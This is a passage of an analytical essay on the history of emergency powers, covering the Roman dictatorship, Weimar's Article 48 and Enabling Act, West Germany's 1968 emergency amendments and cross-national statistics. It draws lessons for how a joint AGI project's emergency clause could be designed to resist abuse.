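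How far others could stop a dictator is just as uncertain. Livy, the main source for the early Republic, writes that people were afraid when they first saw a dictator's axes, which a note in Perseids' *Ab urbe condita* (1912) explains as the sign of a power over life and death without appeal. Yet he also describes tribunes who refused to let a dictator hold elections in 353 BC. In about 325 BC the dictator Papirius Cursor tried to execute his master of the horse, Quintus Fabius Rullianus, for fighting a battle against orders. Fabius escaped to Rome, where his father appealed to the tribunes and the people. Papirius spared him only after the people had begged for his life, so nobody settled whether the appeal was lawful. Easton's *A New Perspective on the Early Roman Dictatorship* (2010) quotes Andrew Lintott, a leading historian of the Roman constitution, who concludes that no statute or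 clear rule fixed the extent of a dictator's power, and the Romans argued about it case by case.

### The size and quality of the record

Modern lists of dictatorships differ by a few entries. Key to Umbria's *Roman Republic* collects counts from Wilson and from Stephen Oakley, who wrote a commentary on Livy.

| Period | Recorded dictatorships | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| 501–367 BC | 20 | War, and some civil conflict |
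| 363–300 BC | 38 | War, elections and ritual |
| 300–220 BC | 12 | Mostly civil or ritual; only one dictator is on record as leading an army |
| 220–202 BC | 12 | Eight held elections |

Some dictators had two tasks and the purpose of others is unclear, so an overall percentage for each use would be falsely precise. But by the time of the war against Hannibal (218–201 BC), most dictators were appointed to run elections. Even in the fourth century, the historian Timothy Cornell argues, dictators with armies were becoming routine substitutes for busy consuls. Between 327 and 304 BC, during a long war with the Samnites of central Italy, the Romans appointed 17 dictators. A man whose only task was to preside over a vote or drive in a nail had few chances to seize the state, so the figure of none in 85 makes the office look safer than it was.

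The earliest cases are also the least reliable. Livy, born in 59 BC, more than four centuries after the supposed first dictator, admits he is not certain who that was. Cornell accepts only one of the five early dictatorships that tradition gives to the general Marcus Furius Camillus. Díaz Fernández (2023), in a review of Wilson's book, adds that most of the sources are late and that the careers of Sulla and Caesar distort their accounts. Easton goes further, arguing that early dictators had only the ordinary powers of a consul. On this view, later Romans imagined the early dictators as absolute rulers because Sulla had been one.

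Even a perfect record from 363 BC onwards would be consistent with a fair amount of risk. Suppose each of those 62 dictators had the same independent chance, p, of seizing power. The chance of 62 safe dictatorships in a row is (1 − p)⁶², which is still 5% when p is 4.7%. At that rate, a clause invoked ten times would have a 38% chance of producing at least one seizure. The real uncertainty is greater because the dictatorships were not independent, since the same few families ran the same city under the same customs.

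### Dictators who tested the limits

The most famous dictator is Lucius Quinctius Cincinnatus. In the traditional story, envoys found him working on his farm in 458 BC and asked him to rescue a trapped Roman army. He won the war and went home after about fifteen days. In 439 BC, as an old man, he served again and resigned after 21 days. Livy wrote partly to give readers models of good and bad character, and nobody can say how much of this happened. Devereaux points out that other dictators gave up their power too, and that only Cincinnatus's speed was unusual. The six-month term was too short to achieve much beyond the task, and a man who left early gained a reputation that helped him later. Even a short dictatorship could do harm, though. During Cincinnatus's term in 439, the master of the horse killed Spurius Maelius, a rich man who had handed out cheap grain and whom the senators accused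 of wanting to be king.

Lucius Manlius was made dictator in 363 BC to drive in the sacred nail, but he wanted to fight the Hernici, a neighbouring people, and began to conscript an army. The tribunes opposed him and he had to resign. The next year one of them prosecuted him. According to Livy, the case collapsed when Manlius's son visited the tribune at home and threatened him with a knife. A former dictator could therefore be prosecuted, but the tribunes stopped the war by resisting Manlius during his term. Bellomo reports that in the 66 cases Wilson examined, only one dictator tried to stay on beyond his mandate. Others did extra work, usually because someone had asked them to.

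In the next decade, several dictators caused less obvious trouble by using the office to try to keep plebeians out of the consulship. A law of 367 BC had opened one of the two consulships to plebeians, the citizens outside Rome's old patrician families. In 353 BC the patrician Titus Manlius Torquatus was named dictator for a war that never came. He tried to have two patricians elected consul, but the elections were still undecided when he resigned. The following year the dictator Gaius Julius, whose war was also a false alarm, tried the same thing and failed, though the caretakers who followed him succeeded. In 351 BC, Livy writes, a dictator was appointed solely to stop the law from being applied. The next year a dictator restored the patrician monopoly and was himself elected consul.

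None of these men stayed in power illegally, which is probably why van den Berge can say that the sources report no abuse before the first century BC. But a faction was using an emergency office to get around a law it disliked, and twice it did so after the emergency had passed. A joint AGI project could suffer the same kind of harm if, for instance, an emergency body used its powers to choose the next director before handing them back on time.

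The best-documented case comes from 217 BC, after Hannibal destroyed a Roman army at Lake Trasimene. The surviving consul was away. According to Livy, in the extracts in *Livy, Polybius and Plutarch on Fabius Maximus*, only the consul could name a dictator, and messengers could not easily reach him, so the people chose Quintus Fabius Maximus themselves. According to Devereaux, they also forced Marcus Minucius on Fabius as deputy, but Plutarch writes in his life of Fabius that Fabius appointed Minucius. Plutarch also mentions an old rule that a dictator needed permission to ride a horse, perhaps to remind him that he depended on the people.

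Fabius wore Hannibal down by avoiding battle, which many Romans found humiliating. When Minucius won a small success, the assembly gave him powers equal to the dictator's. Minucius soon led his half of the army into a trap, and Fabius had to rescue him. The Romans later regarded the attempt to undermine Fabius as a disaster. The assembly's ability to change an emergency power during the emergency was a strong protection against tyranny, but the assembly used it to punish a commander whose slow strategy was working.

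### The lapse of the office and the final decree

After 202 BC the Romans stopped appointing dictators, although they never abolished the office. Their wars had moved to Spain, Greece, Africa and Asia, so a defeat no longer threatened the city within days. Proconsuls, who held a consul's powers without being one of the year's two consuls, could command abroad for years without a colleague who could veto them. With more commanders available, one consul could usually stay in Rome to hold elections. Wilson also argues that the senators preferred to manage crises collectively and were reluctant to trust one man. Díaz Fernández notes that nobody seems to have called for a dictator even when Spartacus's slave revolt threatened Rome in the 70s BC.

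Rome still needed exceptional powers, however, and now granted them through offices with weaker limits. Like a dictator, a proconsul had one large task and great freedom to carry it out, but he did not have to resign after a few months, and several proconsuls could hold such commands at once.

At home, the Senate turned to what historians call the final decree. In 133 BC a consul refused to use force against Tiberius Gracchus, a tribune who was pushing through land reform, and a crowd of senators and their followers killed Tiberius without legal authority. When his brother Gaius led a protest in 121 BC, the Senate issued the decree, urging the consul Lucius Opimius to see that the state came to no harm. Opimius had 3,000 of Gaius's supporters executed without trial, according to museum-digital, an online museum catalogue.

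The decree created no new office, set no term, listed no powers and did not clearly suspend any law. In it, the Senate told the existing consuls that it would support them, but left open whether they could ignore a citizen's right of appeal. A tribune prosecuted Opimius in 120 BC to settle the question, and the court acquitted him. In 63 BC the consul Cicero relied on a similar decree when he executed five conspirators without trial, but his enemies drove him into exile five years later. These cases are an early test of Gross's idea that officials should act first and face public judgment afterwards. The results were inconsistent and depended heavily on which side was stronger when the judgment came.

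Cicero defended emergency action with the maxim that the safety of the people is the supreme law. As Dyzenhaus observes in *The Safety of the People Is the Supreme Law*, this leaves rights dependent on some official's judgment of what safety requires. Benjamin Straumann argues in *Crisis and Constitutionalism* (2016) that the growing use of emergency measures also led Cicero and others to state openly, for the first time, that some constitutional rules stand above ordinary politics. The Romans had managed without such a theory while everyone followed the customs, and by the time they developed one, generals with armies could ignore it.

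The decree also covered fights between Romans, which the dictatorship may never have handled well. In his later article *Dictatorship* (1926), Schmitt doubts the old stories of dictators who put down revolts. If he is right, the dictatorship's record of safe use comes almost entirely from foreign wars, elections and rituals. The office would hardly have been tested in fights between Romans, where one side could use emergency powers to destroy the other.

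### What Sulla and Caesar removed

In 88 BC, years before he became dictator, the consul Sulla captured Rome with his army because his enemies had taken a command away from him. He left for a war in the east, came back in 83 and won a civil war the following year. By then one consul was dead and the other had fled. Custom called for an *interrex*, a caretaker who served for five days and could only arrange the election of new consuls. Sulla had the Senate choose one, but made him propose a law appointing Sulla dictator. The citizens who voted on it knew that Sulla's soldiers were killing his opponents by the thousand.

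That law removed nearly every limit at once. Caesar copied the method and then removed what was left.

| Limit | Dictators before 202 BC | Sulla, from 82 BC | Caesar, 49–44 BC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | A consul, usually on the Senate's advice | An assembly, under threat from his army | An assembly in 49, on a praetor's proposal |
| What is the task? | One stated problem | To write laws and rebuild the constitution | Elections at first, later the same task as Sulla's |
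| Who makes laws? | An assembly had to vote | Sulla, by decree | Caesar, by decree |
| Can tribunes resist? | Apparently, within disputed limits | No | He threatened them with violence |
| When does it end? | When he has finished the task | When Sulla chooses | After 11 days, then a year, then ten years, then never |

Nomi Claire Lazar, a political theorist whom van den Berge cites, counts seven earlier dictators who passed laws that significantly altered the government, but they had needed a vote to do so. Sulla's dictatorship was close to what Schmitt called a sovereign dictatorship, although Sulla presented it as a restoration of the old Republic and gave it up by 79 BC. His former lieutenants soon dismantled parts of his settlement, but the precedent of a dictator without limits remained for the next general who took the city.

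In January 49 BC the Senate passed its final decree against Caesar, who invaded Italy with the army he had led in Gaul. His first dictatorship lasted only 11 days and allowed him to hold elections, in which he became consul. Devereaux supposes that he then renewed the office every six months, but in the usual chronology he was appointed for about a year in 48 and for ten years in 46. Early in 44 he became *dictator perpetuo*, usually translated as "dictator for life", although Wilson takes it to mean "without interruption" and thinks Caesar might one day have resigned in favour of an heir. Some of Caesar's supporters had hoped he would step down as Sulla had. The new title ended that hope, and within two months a group of senators killed him.

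Mark Antony, once Caesar's master of the horse, then passed a law that made it a capital crime to propose a dictator or to accept the office. The law was popular and nobody broke it. But Caesar's heir Augustus, who turned down the dictatorship in 22 BC, still ruled as an autocrat through other powers. This fits Machiavelli's view that the title mattered little.

### Why the office was safe for so long

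Limiting dictators to six months rather than a year was probably not decisive in protecting Rome, because consuls commanded armies for a whole year and none of them seized the state in these three centuries either. Much longer commands do seem to have mattered. Sulla had led troops for three straight years when he first marched on Rome, and Caesar had spent about eight years with his army in Gaul. Devereaux thinks such long service did more to make soldiers loyal to their general than the slow change from a citizen militia to a professional army did. After years under one man, soldiers could also fear that if he lost, their own service would be treated as a crime.

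The effect of separating the consul who named a dictator from the man who held the power is harder to test. The separation made self-promotion more difficult, since an ambitious consul needed his colleague's help. But it gave no protection when two people wanted the same thing, as the patrician dictators of the 350s show. A joint AGI project would have the same weakness if the US declared the emergency and an American director used the powers. Sulla and Caesar avoided the rule by having their powers granted another way.

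Wilson and van den Berge give most weight to custom and trust. The Senate trusted the consul to choose the right man, and everyone trusted the dictator to leave. Livy describes how, in about 310 BC, the Senate asked the consul Fabius Rullianus to name Papirius Cursor dictator for a second time. Papirius had once tried to execute Fabius, but Fabius made the appointment, in silence. Custom also explains why dictators resigned before the time limit required them to. Lazar (2013), in *Why Rome Didn't Bark in the Night*, adds that the Romans used the office cautiously but accepted it as a legitimate part of a flexible system. But historians know about the custom mainly from the behaviour it is supposed to explain. Custom was also easier to keep while rivals expected to take turns in office and could punish anyone who refused to leave.

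That ability to punish depended on the army. For most of the period, Roman soldiers were citizens who served for a campaign and went home to vote, so a dictator who wanted to abolish the Republic would have had to persuade his own troops to give up their political rights. In Livy's account on Perseids, when Papirius tried to execute his deputy, Fabius, in front of the troops, they nearly mutinied in Fabius's support. Bellomo thinks the loyalty of early armies is still debatable. But the order of events favors this explanation over the others, because Sulla's troops took Rome in 88 BC, six years before he became dictator.

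Custom may still have mattered. Trust among the leading families, short commands and the citizen militia all weakened in roughly the same period, and one city's history cannot separate their effects. The old dictatorship had also disappeared before armies became loyal to their generals, so nobody knows whether its rules would have held against such an army. The timing does show that the most dangerous power developed outside the emergency office, in ordinary commands that the Senate kept extending because they were useful. In a joint AGI project, the nearest equivalent would be routine control over the datacentres and the model weights, which a member could build up over years without anyone invoking the fast-track clause.

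## Article 48 of the Weimar Constitution

Germany's 1919 constitution put in writing much of what the Romans had left to custom. Article 48 specified who could use emergency powers, listed the rights he could suspend, and let parliament cancel his emergency measures. Within fourteen years, however, Adolf Hitler had built a dictatorship that German judges accepted as legal. Records from Germany's Weimar Republic (1919–1933) are far better than those from early Rome, so historians can trace how each safeguard failed, often to a particular vote or signature.

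### What the article allowed

The republic had an elected president, who appointed the chancellor, and a parliament, the Reichstag, which passed laws and could vote the chancellor out. A second chamber, the Reichsrat, represented the governments of the federal states. Article 48 had five paragraphs.

1. If a state failed in its legal duties, the president could use the army to make it comply.
2. If something seriously disturbed or endangered public security and order, the president could take the measures needed to restore them, with the army if necessary. He could also suspend seven rights for a time: personal liberty, the inviolability of the home, the privacy of letters and telephone calls, free expression, assembly, association, and property.
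3. He had to inform the Reichstag without delay, and had to revoke the measures if the Reichstag demanded it.
4. When delay was dangerous, a state government could take similar measures provisionally, and the president or the Reichstag could make it revoke them.
5. A national law would settle the details.

The Reichstag never passed the law that was meant to settle the details of Article 48. Hugo Preuß, who drafted the constitution, argued in 1923 that such a law would restrict the president's powers. Limits might be desirable in calmer times, but the republic then needed a president who was as free to act as possible. Yet *Artikel 48 der Weimarer Verfassung* (Endo, 2024) reports Carl Schmitt's finding that members of the assembly that adopted the constitution had relied mainly on the promised law to calm fears of abuse. A government in a crisis has a reason to put off limits on its own powers,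 and once the crisis has passed, the limits no longer seem urgent. If the founders of an AGI project left the details of a fast-track clause to a later protocol, they could prevent the same delay by making the clause unusable until they had agreed on the protocol.

Without the implementing law, jurists argued about whether the seven listed rights limited the president. Most believed that he could override those rights but nothing else in the constitution. Schmitt disagreed. In 1921 he had found it absurd that the article let a president attack towns with poison gas but also specifically assured him that he could ban newspapers. *The state of emergency in the Weimar Republic* (2010) recounts that at a conference in Jena in 1924, Schmitt and Erwin Jacobi argued that the president could depart from other parts of the constitution if this was necessary to save its "political substance". Preuß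 held that the president could set a rule aside in a particular case but never change it. The article did not expressly let the president make laws, but governments came to use it for that purpose.

Every decree also needed the signature of the chancellor or another minister. This check worked best when the chancellor had a majority in the Reichstag and could refuse the president. A chancellor without a majority depended on the president to stay in office, so he was unlikely to refuse to sign.

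The Reichstag's right to revoke decrees had a more serious weakness, because Article 25 let the president dissolve the Reichstag. An election had to follow within 60 days, but the new Reichstag might not meet until about three months after the dissolution. In the meantime the president could reissue a revoked decree, and no parliament was sitting to revoke it again. Article 25 allowed only one dissolution for the same cause, but the president stated the cause and could give a different one next time.

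Suppose the members of a parliamentary majority attach a value v to ending a decree, expect to lose L in an early election, and think the chance of the decree staying cancelled is q. They gain from revoking it only if qv exceeds L. If v = 10 and L = 4, q must be above 0.4. If the president is known to be ready to dissolve parliament and reissue the decree, q is close to zero, so the majority may leave in force a decree it strongly opposes.

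### Ebert and the crisis of 1923

Friedrich Ebert, the Social Democrat who was president until his death in 1925, used Article 48 on 136 occasions, about 25 a year, usually with the agreement of the government and the parties in parliament. The hardest test came in 1923, when French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, money lost value by the hour, and Communists joined the governments of Saxony and Thuringia while secretly planning a revolution. Ebert sent in troops to remove them. The republic survived the year, and a president who had to wait for a divided parliament might well have acted too late.

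Alongside Article 48, the Weimar Republic relied on two Enabling Acts, passed by the Reichstag in October and December 1923, which let the cabinet issue rules with the force of law. *From the Wartime State of Siege to Weimar's Early Years* (Stibbe, 2024) traces the idea to the First World War, when the Reichstag lent its economic powers to the Bundesrat, the chamber that represented the German princes and city-states. The Reichstag could cancel the Bundesrat's decrees but very rarely tried. Its members more often complained that the decrees came too slowly. By 1923 the centrist parties had concluded that a temporary dictatorship on parliament's terms could protect democracy and was better than handing power to the army.

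The October act gave Gustav Stresemann's coalition power over financial, economic and social matters. It would lapse if the government, or even the parties in it, changed. Stresemann's coalition broke up within weeks, and the next government, under Wilhelm Marx, needed a new act in December. *Das Ermächtigungsgesetz vom 24. März 1933* (1953), by the German legal scholar Hans Schneider, records the October act's lapse conditions and is the fullest account cited here of the later and much more famous Enabling Act.

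Even in these years, governments stretched Article 48. In 1922 Bavaria used the fourth paragraph to resist a national law for the protection of the republic, and went unpunished. Preuß later wrote that the drafters would have reworded or dropped the paragraph if they had foreseen this. Ebert also let governments use the article against inflation, although it was doubtful whether "public security and order" covered economic policy. Chancellors in the next depression relied on that interpretation much more.

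### The revocation of July 1930

The last government with a reliable majority fell in March 1930. Paul von Hindenburg, a former field marshal who had been president since 1925, appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Catholic Centre Party as chancellor. TIME reported that Brüning walked into his first confidence vote with a red briefcase that everyone knew held a signed order dissolving the Reichstag.

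In July Brüning proposed tax increases to cover the budget deficit. Weimarer Republik's *July 1930*, part of an online chronology, gives the sequence:

- On 16 July the Reichstag rejected the bill by 256 votes to 193, and the government put a modified version into force by decree under Article 48.
- On 18 July the Reichstag annulled the decree by 236 votes to 221. If eight members had changed sides, it would have stood.
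- Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day, and the government later issued the measures again in a modified form.

*Passersby Read Election Posters for Various Parties Campaigning for the Reichstag Election*, from the archive German History in Documents and Images, calls it unconstitutional to decree a bill that the Reichstag had just voted down. The decree was certainly not a response to parliamentary delay, since the Reichstag had already decided. TIME's *GERMANY* column explained that if the Social Democrats' motion to annul the decree passed, Hindenburg could still get his way by dissolving the house and "decreeing the budget all over again", but asked whether he would dare.

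Germans voted on 14 September, 58 days after the dissolution. The Nazis, who had held 12 seats, won 107 and became the second-largest party. The Communists also gained seats. According to Weimarer Republik's *September 1930*, the two extremes now had so many seats that a majority able to govern was practically impossible. The Social Democrats decided to tolerate Brüning's government without joining it.

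In December, after Hindenburg had signed a new set of austerity decrees, Nationalists and Communists moved to revoke them and lost by 293 votes to 253, according to a news report in Papers Past's *German Finance*. The Social Democrats voted to keep the decrees. According to Weimarer Republik's *December 1930*, they knew that revocation could bring another dissolution, and they had also negotiated some benefits for workers. L had risen because an election would have been far more dangerous for them than it had looked in July, and Hindenburg's response in July had shown them that q was close to zero. By 1931, according to TIME's *GERMANY* column, the Reichstag routinely met about every six months, passed a vote of confidence and adjourned, and Brüning went on ruling by decree.

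The pattern returned in September 1932 under Franz von Papen, who had even less support. Weimarer Republik describes how Papen put a dissolution order on the desk of Hermann Göring, the Nazi president of the Reichstag, when Communist members moved to repeal two of Papen's economic decrees. Göring let the members vote anyway, but the government treated the result as void because Hindenburg had already dissolved the Reichstag.

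In an AGI project, the members' right to cancel emergency measures would be as weak as the Reichstag's was under Article 48 if the emergency body could suspend the members' council, replace its delegates or postpone its meetings. The charter would have to forbid the emergency body to do any of these, or to reissue a cancelled measure without the council's consent.

### Decrees in place of statutes

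The balance between parliament and president changed within two years. The last column divides the number of decrees by the number of statutes.

| Year | Days the Reichstag sat | Statutes it passed | Decrees under Article 48 | Decrees per statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 94 | 98 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1931 | 41 | 34 | 42 | 1.2 |
| 1932 | 13 | 5 | 60 | 12 |

Schneider counts 42 decrees for 1931, and other lists give 44. These figures don't measure the decrees' importance, and they probably understate the change because many decrees let the cabinet issue further rules, some of which altered the decrees themselves.

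The number of decrees alone does not prove abuse. Ebert used the article more often in his presidency than Hindenburg did in these three years, but Ebert's decrees usually had the support of parties that could have passed a law, given time. Brüning and Papen used decrees because no majority would pass their laws. After that, an ordinary budget could count as an emergency, and it was hard to say what would end the emergency.

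### The takeover of Prussia

Prussia contained about three-fifths of the German population and had its own government, led by the Social Democrat Otto Braun, which controlled a large police force. On 20 July 1932 President Hindenburg used the first two paragraphs of Article 48 to put Papen, the chancellor, in charge of Prussia. The *Ordinance of the President Regarding the Restoration of Public Safety and Order* (translated by Tschentscher) set no end date. It made the chancellor commissioner for Prussia, let him dismiss its ministers, and gave him all the powers of its prime minister.

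Braun's government sued. Schmitt represented the national government, and in his closing statement in *Prussia contra Reich* he treated the constitutionality of the new Prussian leadership as the only real question. The court in Leipzig ruled on 25 October, 97 days after the takeover. According to Weimarer Republik's *October 1932*, it held that the president could temporarily take powers away from the Prussian government and appoint a commissioner, but could not remove the government completely and for good.

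The old ministers therefore kept the right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat and the Prussian parliament, while Papen's commissioners ran the police and the ministries. A news report in Papers Past's *Prussian Dictatorship* complained that the judgment gave legal support to three governments at once. In practice the commissioners carried on as before. The legal magazine JUSTICE blames the constitution for not giving the Leipzig court full powers of constitutional review. The judges limited the takeover on paper, but they let the people who controlled the police decide how long the temporary takeover would last.

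Even that limit lasted less than four months. When Hitler, the new chancellor, first visited the Reichsrat on 2 February 1933, he found Braun's delegates in the Prussian seats and demanded a change. Four days later Hindenburg signed a decree removing the powers the court had protected. According to Schneider, Braun's ministers went back to court the next day but dropped the case when they resigned in March, so the court never had the chance to enforce its judgment.

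### The Reichstag Fire Decree

On 27 February 1933, six days before an election, somebody set fire to the Reichstag building. Hitler's government called the fire the start of a Communist revolution, and the next day Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48. In Tschentscher's translation, *President's Ordinance to Protect Nation and State*, the decree suspended all seven of the rights listed in Article 48 "for the time being". The police could now hold opponents without trial, ban their newspapers and search their homes.

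The government had dissolved the Reichstag on 1 February, so no parliament was sitting to revoke the decree. After the election on 5 March, the Nazis and their nationalist partners held 340 of the 647 seats and did not want to revoke it. The decree's second section was just as important because it let the cabinet temporarily take over the powers of any state that failed to keep order, and the cabinet itself decided when a state had failed. The cabinet soon used this power to install commissioners in nine states, including Bavaria and Saxony.

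Schneider shows that no government revoked or even narrowed the decree while the regime lasted, although Hindenburg's chief of staff later claimed that the government had soon repealed it. The decree applied "for the time being", so there was no set date after which people could object that it was still in force.

### The Enabling Act and its sunset clause

Under Article 48, Hitler still needed Hindenburg's signature and, in theory, the Reichstag's tolerance. He had demanded an Enabling Act in November 1932, before he became chancellor, and his cabinet discussed how to get one at its first meeting. The Reichstag passed the act under the procedure for changing the constitution, separately from Article 48. It let the cabinet make laws without the Reichstag, the Reichsrat or the president, including laws that departed from the constitution.

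Such an act required two-thirds of the Reichstag's members (432 of 647) to be present, and two-thirds of those present to vote for it. The government feared that opponents would stay away to prevent a quorum. It therefore had the Reichstag change its rules to count members who were absent without an excuse as present, and to let Göring alone decide who had an excuse. The Centre Party agreed. In Schneider's view, the Reichstag had already departed from the constitution with this vote, before it considered the act.

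On 23 March the act passed by 444 votes to 94, with only the Social Democrats opposed. By then, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Enabling Act*, the Nazis had kept all 81 Communists and 26 of the 120 Social Democrats out of their seats. The table shows what the result would have been with different votes from the missing members and the 72 Centre members who attended, with all other votes unchanged.

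| Case | Votes in favour | Members present | Share in favour | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 444 | 538 | 82.5% | Yes |
| The Centre votes no | 372 | 538 | 69.1% | Yes |
| The 107 missing members attend and vote no | 444 | 645 | 68.8% | Yes |
| Both | 372 | 645 | 57.7% | No |

The arrests of opponents and the Centre's consent therefore do not fully explain the result. If the 94 Social Democrats and only 13 other members had stayed away, 431 would have been present, one short of a quorum, but the new rule let Göring count absentees as present. Armed Nazis also surrounded the session, and nobody can know how each member would have voted without that threat.

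The Centre also relied on a promise when it voted. Brüning later recalled that Hitler agreed to give the party a letter offering to undo the Fire Decree's restrictions on civil liberties. The letter never came, although Hitler's side insisted it had already been delivered. Schneider doubts Brüning's timing, since the last two readings of the bill took about four minutes. But he thinks the talks took place, probably in the three-hour break after Hitler's speech. If so, the Centre gave up parliament's power to make laws in return for an unwritten promise to end a temporary decree.

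The Reichsrat approved the act unanimously the same evening. Blocking it would have taken 23 votes. Commissioners now directed 20 votes: the Prussian government's 13, which the Leipzig court had reserved for Braun's ministers, and Saxony's seven. Schneider leaves open whether other votes were also improper.

The Prussian case is a warning about temporary suspensions in an AGI project. Suppose five of Forethought's nine founders support a treaty amendment and four oppose it. The amendment needs two-thirds of the votes, so it fails. If an emergency body suspends one opponent and leaves the seat empty, five votes out of eight are still too few. But if the body appoints a commissioner who casts that founder's vote in favor, the amendment passes with six votes out of nine. A charter could prevent this by barring anyone from voting on behalf of a suspended member.

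The Enabling Act contained limits of its own, and the government got past all of them:

- It protected the Reichstag as an institution. In July 1933 the government banned every party except the Nazis, and the Reichstag remained as an audience for Hitler's speeches.
- It protected the Reichsrat. The government put the states under its control within weeks and abolished the chamber in February 1934.
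- It protected the president's rights. When Hindenburg was dying in August 1934, the government merged his office with Hitler's.
- It would lapse if another cabinet replaced the present one. Alfred Hugenberg, the leader of the nationalists, left the cabinet in June 1933, but lawyers agreed that it was still the same cabinet as long as Hitler led it. The wording of October 1923, which mentioned the parties in the government, would have been harder to explain away.
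- It would expire on 1 April 1937, as the text in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act* states. A Reichstag made up entirely of Nazis renewed it in 1937 and again in 1939. In May 1943 Hitler extended it by his own decree.

These limits protected the names of institutions but not their independence. The sunset clause depended on a vote by parliament, but the holder of the power now chose its members. Hitler's cabinet passed 218 laws in 1933, while the Reichstag passed only seven more before the regime ended, two of them to extend the act.

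The act also made resistance harder. Arnold Brecht, who had represented Prussia in the Reichsrat, thought that judges and civil servants would probably have defended the republic against an open coup. But they saw no lawful alternative to obedience once the president had appointed Hitler and the Reichstag had voted. A legal deadline can help people recognise a usurper, as Ackerman hoped, but a vote that looks lawful can persuade them that there is nothing to resist. Hitler understood this, and later said that he had come to power legally to avoid trouble with the army.

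### Did Article 48 cause the collapse?

Endo notes that many studies treat the abuse of Article 48 in Hindenburg's later years as a key cause of the republic's collapse. The drafters had meant the article for the rarest cases, according to German History in Documents and Images' *Caricature of Heinrich Brüning*, but it became a regular tool of government. The rival explanation is that the republic had lost the parliamentary majority that any democratic government needed. On this view, the decrees filled a gap the parties had left, and Germany would have had no budget without the decrees.

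The events of July 1930 support the first explanation. The moderate parties still held most of the seats, and Brüning made no serious attempt to negotiate with them, partly because he could use a decree instead. The Nazis won 107 seats in the election that followed the dissolution. Without it, the Reichstag elected in May 1928 could have sat until 1932. So Articles 48 and 25 helped destroy the majority whose absence later justified the decrees. But unemployment was rising quickly, and the Nazis would probably have made large gains whenever the next election came.

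The second explanation is stronger for the period after September 1930. Nazis and Communists could combine to bring down a government but would never have formed one together, and a better emergency clause would not have changed that. The comparison with 1923 also supports it, because Germany then had the same article and an economic crisis at least as severe, but the centrist parties could still agree to grant emergency powers and to limit them. However, Ebert wanted the republic to survive, while Hindenburg was willing to replace parliamentary government, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the majority from the effect of the president.

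Article 48 only partly explains the dictatorship. Hindenburg needed no emergency power to appoint Hitler, and the Reichstag passed the Enabling Act as a constitutional amendment. Article 48 contributed most directly through the takeover of Prussia and the Fire Decree, which gave Hitler control of the police and the states before that vote. Its use probably also did slower damage by getting parties and officials used to government without parliament.

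The events of July 1930 showed that a parliament's right to revoke emergency decrees is not safe when the executive can dissolve parliament. But we cannot infer from the German case alone how often countries with a provision like Article 48 lose their democracy. Scholars study this case closely because it ended in disaster, and countries that used similar powers and then gave them up get much less attention.

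### The amendments of 1968

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, removed several of Weimar's weaknesses. It made the president largely ceremonial and let parliament, now called the Bundestag, dismiss a chancellor only by electing a successor. It also barred amendments to certain principles, including democracy and the division into states. In the Weimar years, leading jurists had held that two-thirds of the Reichstag could change any part of the constitution.

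The Basic Law did not at first contain full rules for war or invasion. The Western Allies had troops in the country to protect, and wanted such rules before they gave up their remaining rights there. A coalition of the two largest parties passed the rules on 30 May 1968. The main part covers a "state of defence", which requires an armed attack on German territory or the immediate threat of one.

| Weakness in Weimar | Rule since 1968 |
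|---|---|
| The president decided when an emergency existed. | The Bundestag decides, by two-thirds of the votes cast and at least a majority of its members. The Bundesrat, which represents the states, must consent. |
| The president could dissolve a parliament that revoked his decrees. | Nobody may dissolve the Bundestag during a state of defence. |
| No parliament sat between a dissolution and the next session. | If the Bundestag's term runs out, it continues until six months after the state of defence ends. If it cannot meet, a Joint Committee of members of both chambers replaces it. |
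| The president could suspend seven basic rights. | The government gains a few specific powers, such as holding a person for up to four days if no judge is available. |
| Decrees could stay in force indefinitely. | Emergency laws lapse at the latest six months after the state of defence ends. |
| The court was weak and a decree could undo its ruling. | Nobody may impair the Constitutional Court's position or its work. |
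| The national government could take over a state and keep it. | In an internal emergency it may direct a state's police, but must stop if the Bundesrat demands it. |
| The Enabling Act let the cabinet override the constitution. | The Joint Committee may not amend or suspend the Basic Law. |

The Joint Committee is the most useful model for an AGI project. Two-thirds of its members come from the Bundestag, in proportion to party strength, and one-third from the Bundesrat. No minister may hold one of the Bundestag's seats. An AGI project could choose a small body for fast decisions in the same way, so that members who might oppose an emergency measure would be represented in the body that approved it. If an attack is too sudden for a vote, the Basic Law treats the state of defence as declared from the moment the attack began. An automatic trigger would be riskier in an AGI charter, because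 a dangerous advance by a rival AI developer is harder to recognise than an armed attack.

A state of defence under Germany's Basic Law has no fixed end date. The Bundestag, with the Bundesrat's consent, can end it at any time and must do so when the danger has passed, but it continues until they act. Declaring one requires a two-thirds majority, so the system works only if parties loyal to the constitution hold at least two-thirds of the votes. In the Reichstag of July 1932, the Nazis and Communists together held more than half the seats and could have blocked any declaration under this rule. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so nobody knows how the rules would work in a real emergency.

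## Statistical studies of states of emergency

Researchers estimate how often emergency powers damage a democracy by comparing many countries. In their 2024 book *State of Emergency*, the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt report that nine out of ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. In *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (2018), they counted at least 137 countries that had declared an emergency between 1985 and 2014.

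### How often democracies decline under an emergency

The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied sixty democracies from 1974 to 2016. They measured democracy with data from V-Dem, which draws on assessments by more than 3,000 country experts. Their article *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) reports 54 cases in these data in which a democracy eroded substantially or broke down. Lührmann and Rooney matched these cases with two sources on declared emergencies and controlled for influences such as economic development and inequality.

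*When Democracy has a Fever* (Lührmann and Rooney, 2019) found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition of the working paper, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%. Both editions cover sixty democracies over the same years, so later events cannot explain the increase. It probably came from changes in how the researchers coded the data or built their statistical model. *Comparative Politics* published the article in 2021 under the second edition's title, so 75% is the better figure to quote. It is still only a rough guide, because the estimate rose this much without any new years of data.

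The figure is also easy to misread because both risks it compares are small. If all sixty countries had been democracies for the full 43 years, 54 declines would mean a risk of about 2% a year that a decline would begin in each country. If that were the risk without an emergency, an increase of 59% would raise it to 3.2%, and an increase of 75% to 3.5%.

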